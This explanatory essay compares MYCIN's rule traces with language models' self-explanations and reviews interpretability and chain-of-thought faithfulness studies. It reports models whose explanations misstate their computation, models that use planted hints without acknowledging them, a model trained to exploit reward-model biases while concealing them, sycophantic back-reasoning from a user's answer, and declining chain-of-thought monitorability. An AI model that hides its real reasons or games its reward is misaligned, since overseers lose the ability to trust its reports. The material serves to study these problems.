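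Sparse models will probably come to need less computation, since the first ones were built to work at all and not to be efficient. Gao and colleagues also suggest a less ambitious goal than a readable version of the best models. They would build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and look for its mechanisms in larger models. This approach depends on sparse and ordinary models working in similar ways. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second example, involving colons in Python, worked less well.

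### The same question put to MYCIN

A doctor who asked MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion got a rule and the facts that satisfied it. The graph's explanation of the Dallas answer looks similar, with "Texas" and "capital" as the facts and "Austin" as the conclusion. But MYCIN printed the rule it had used, whereas the graph is a hypothesis about the model that researchers had to test by experiment. MYCIN's explanation also appeared as soon as the doctor typed HOW and was available for every conclusion, whereas the graphs explain a quarter of the model's.

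MYCIN's rules were general too. Rule 9 applied to any organism, while the graph for Dallas covers only one prompt. The researchers had to build another for Oakland. Ameisen and colleagues tried to identify connections that hold for every prompt, but found most of them hard to understand. The programs extracted by MIPS and by Huang and colleagues apply to every input, which makes them much closer to MYCIN's rules, but so far they come only from small networks with well-defined tasks.

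An extracted description can also go out of date. Editing one of MYCIN's rules changed its explanation too, but a tree or program extracted from a neural network doesn't change when someone retrains the network, so it may no longer be true. Stan and colleagues list this drift among the common pitfalls of extraction.

Neither kind of explanation justifies what the system concludes. The graph shows that the model went from Texas to Austin, but not why anyone should believe that Austin is the capital. Similarly, MYCIN could not explain what tetracycline does to children's teeth. But MYCIN's explanations could only return knowledge that its builders had put in, whereas extraction can find rules that nobody wrote. For example, no one at OpenAI had decided that a model should count brackets by taking an average.

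## When a language model explains its answer in words, is the explanation true?

Language models are made of learned numbers, yet they can produce a fluent explanation of an answer when asked. The old argument that a classifier made of learned numbers cannot explain its outputs therefore needs restating. Such systems can produce explanations, but the explanations may not be faithful to the computation behind the answer.

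A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next one. An explanation can therefore influence the answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Reasoning written first is usually called a *chain of thought*, and its later steps can draw on the earlier ones, much as a person doing a long calculation refers back to notes.

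### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

The attribution graph showed instead that the model had worked along two paths at once. One path made a rough estimate, in which features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, going from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Together they gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found no step that carried a 1.

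They also tested the last-digit feature on a list of academic citations, where the model had to predict a year of publication. The journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959, so the right year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

Other language models also add in ways that schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines a position around a circle with a position along a line. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes circular representations in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. A clock face with ten hours, numbered 0 to 9, shows how a circle helps. Moving forward 9 hours from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 +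 9, without carrying.

Claude's reply justifies the answer, since carrying the 1 shows why 95 is correct, but it is false as an account of how Claude reached 95. A user can't tell from the reply whether it is a justification or a trace of the computation.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contained many explanations by people who carry the 1, so it learned to write similar ones. Training produced the circuit that adds by adjusting the weights until the sums were right, and nothing in this process required the explanation to match the circuit.

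An explanation written after the answer can still be true. In another test, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below her ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model chose disturbed vision, then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, but the graph showed features for it linking the woman's symptoms to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose loss of appetite instead, which fits an alternative diagnosis involving the gallbladder or bile ducts. The model had therefore used preeclampsia to reach its original answer.

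In a third case, a man with signs of heart failure, the model proposed asking about chest pain and gave sensible medical reasons. It was unclear from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the different diagnoses. All three explanations read equally well, so experiments on the model were needed to find out which to believe.

### People do this too

Psychologists had already found people giving false accounts of their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean–moon", then take a word association test in which they had to name, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the related answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20%.

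When the researchers asked the students why they had chosen Tide, they said it was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all the pairs. When asked directly, about a third thought the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports bore little relation to the real effects. For some answers nobody reported being influenced, and for another, more than twice as many people reported being influenced as actually were.

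In a second experiment, passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice apply a theory about what usually causes such choices, rather than observing their own mental processes. In another experiment, students read a distressing passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the first group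 probably did not base their answers on observing their own reactions.

On this view, people's explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be one that anybody would think of. The language model's explanations fit this pattern too. Preeclampsia is an obvious reason to ask about a patient's vision, and a model trained only on medical textbooks would name it even without access to its own workings. But nobody would guess that a machine adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

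The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some people may have denied the effect of the stockings' position to avoid looking silly. A student who said the box made them think of Tide may also have given a true cause, since the word pairs only made that answer more likely. The researchers asked their questions afterward, so they could not rule out that people would do better if interrupted while deciding. But the general finding has lasted. *Self-Knowledge*, a later review by Wilson and Dunn, still lists many mental processes that people cannot consciously access, including those behind perception and attitudes.

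The doctors whom Clancey asked to justify their rules often could not supply the missing steps either. A hospital that replaces a doctor's verbal explanation with a language model's therefore does not lose a reliable record of the reasoning, but that is no reason to trust the model's explanation.

### What can a model detect about itself?

A model can report some facts about its internal state more accurately than it can describe how it adds numbers. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of written reasoning, cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly.

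Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism that could support such predictions. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. In this model, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Michael Batkin's name did not activate the suppressing features, so the default stayed on. The reply therefore reflected a real internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. This self-knowledge is narrow, because a familiar name does not guarantee that the model knows which sport the person plays, and the mechanism carries no information about how the model reaches its answers.

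Training can also keep an influential internal state out of a model's reports. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. For example, the reward model gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and it learned not to disclose them when asked. Lindsey and colleagues then found a feature inside the model that represented the biases and was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. In one example, suppressing such features cut the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%.

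### Reasoning that comes before the answer

There is more reason to think written reasoning is true, since the model can use it to reach its answer. But even when the model uses a step, the reasoning can be wrong about where that step came from.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied it by 5. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, it always wrote 8 and reached the correct answer, whatever the user had suggested.

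The next step depended on the 0.8, so it was part of the computation. But a reader would think the model had calculated it from the cosine, when it had actually worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to be finding.

Researchers can also test written reasoning by altering it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. Suppose a model has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and a researcher changes the 15 to 14. The model was using that step if its final answer drops from 95 to 94, and probably wasn't if the answer stays at 95. The results varied greatly from task to task. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, models relied more on their reasoning as they grew to 13 billion parameters, and less as they grew beyond that.

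Lanham and colleagues took this to mean that a model may be too capable for a task to reason about it faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions the measure, because a model that can answer a question without written steps will often give the same answer when someone removes them. The test may therefore partly measure how easy the question is.

Some models appear to settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning as though the question were still open. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers found this by reading a model's likely answer from its activations as it wrote.

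### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add an influence to a prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added features that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert or arranging the worked examples so that the correct options formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their explanations did not mention the added features.

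Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved faithfulness a little and then stopped helping. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they learned to do so but mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

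Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model first answered 498 questions with no hint, then answered them again with each hint in turn. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the answer as influenced by the hint and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it.

He checked this in two ways. In the first, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed unclear cases to three language models, which voted. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a passing mention did not count.

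| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (phrase search and vote) | Acknowledged (Claude's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"You chose this answer in an earlier conversation"** | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| **"A Stanford professor believes this is the answer"** | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| **A data tag containing an answer key** | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| **"The automatic grader expects this answer"** | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
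| **An answer obtained by unauthorised access** | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed too few answers to analyse.

The two columns differ most for the professor. The models nearly always mentioned him, but in almost half the cases Claude found that the reasoning did not rest on his opinion. A model might write that the professor favours C, say it will check for itself, and then present an argument for C as though the argument had decided its answer. Whether this counts as an acknowledgement depends on the definition, which is one reason to be wary of any single percentage.

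By Claude's judgement, the average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model itself may have changed. Some of the switches may also have been chance, since rewording a question can change a model's answer. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, where the answer changed in only 650 of 5,976 attempts.

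All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may have raised the scores. He cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with harmful and helpful hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, their explanations are least complete when the models have been given the right answer and readers have little reason to check them.

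Reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the reply, and many products hide it from users or show them only a summary. In a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look harder for arguments for C, and it finds one, writes it down, and chooses C because of it. Every written step contributed to the answer, so the explanation is incomplete but not false.

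The objection is reasonable, but the missing part is often what the reader most needs. In these experiments the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a reader could not learn from the chain of thought what would have changed it. A loan applicant has the same problem if the written reasons for a refusal are all genuine but omit the decisive one.

An explanation can also do well on one test of this kind and badly on another. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained to write shorter chains of thought, which take less computation and time. It measured whether the reasoning helped a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, and whether it revealed a planted influence. Shorter reasoning was mostly worse for prediction, but it revealed the influences about as often as before, except in some cases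 where training had compressed it heavily.

Even when a model has to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, those steps may not contain its real reasoning. Some researchers have hoped that they would, because the model could not reach the answer without them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested this on four models by intervening on their chains of thought, and found failures at all three levels of necessity it examined. The cosine problem suggests how this can happen, since a model may need to write down 0.8 to continue without showing how it got that number.

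### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Most of these studies used models that are no longer among the strongest, and the trend since then is unfavourable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked models' ability to solve problems without writing any steps and their ability to control what the written steps contain, both of which make written reasoning less informative.

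The first ability improves as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A language model's initial training aims to reduce this uncertainty, so ordinary progress also reduces the need for visible reasoning. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. The second ability can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

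draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute likewise reports that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee, including visible reasoning, are weakening.

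Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. As models become able to solve longer problems this way, they will write more of their explanations after the answer, like Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1.

Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that encourages models to put as much information as possible about their output in their chain of thought. The method largely repaired models whose reasoning had become uninformative, and it also improved undamaged models. A chain of thought that predicts what a model will do helps anyone watching for dangerous behaviour. But like TREPAN's trees, it can predict the output without faithfully describing how the model produced it.

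### Is a rule system's trace a fair standard?

MYCIN's explanations were guaranteed to be faithful, because the program printed the rule it was applying. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so no amount of testing can guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

Lyu and colleagues recovered part of the guarantee with a method called *Faithful CoT*. A language model translates a question into a program, in Python or in a logic language called Datalog, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. Suppose the question is how many masks a clinic has left if it buys three boxes of 12 and uses 10. The model writes `3 * 12 - 10`, and the interpreter returns 26. The program is a true account of how the system got from the numbers to the answer, because running it produced the answer.

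The guarantee does not cover the translation of the question into a program. If the model translates the question as if the three boxes held 12 masks altogether, it will write `12 - 10`. The trace will faithfully record the wrong calculation, but the reason for the mistranslation will remain somewhere in the network's weights. Young adds that the method does not extend to open-ended questions, which nobody can translate into a program.

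Faithfulness alone is also too easy a standard, because an explanation can be faithful without helping a user understand the output. A list of a neural network's multiplications and additions would be one example. Another would be a report that rule 4,017 applied because G2 was above 0.6 and G9 was below 0.1, from a symbolic system whose parts are learned and unnamed.

MYCIN's traces were both readable and faithful because doctors had supplied the rules and the vocabulary for a small area of medicine. For a task like that, it is fair to hold a language model to the same standard, since a hospital could use the rules instead. The standard is harder to apply to a question such as why an email sounds rude. No one has written rules that can answer that question, while a language model can answer it, though its reasons may be invented.
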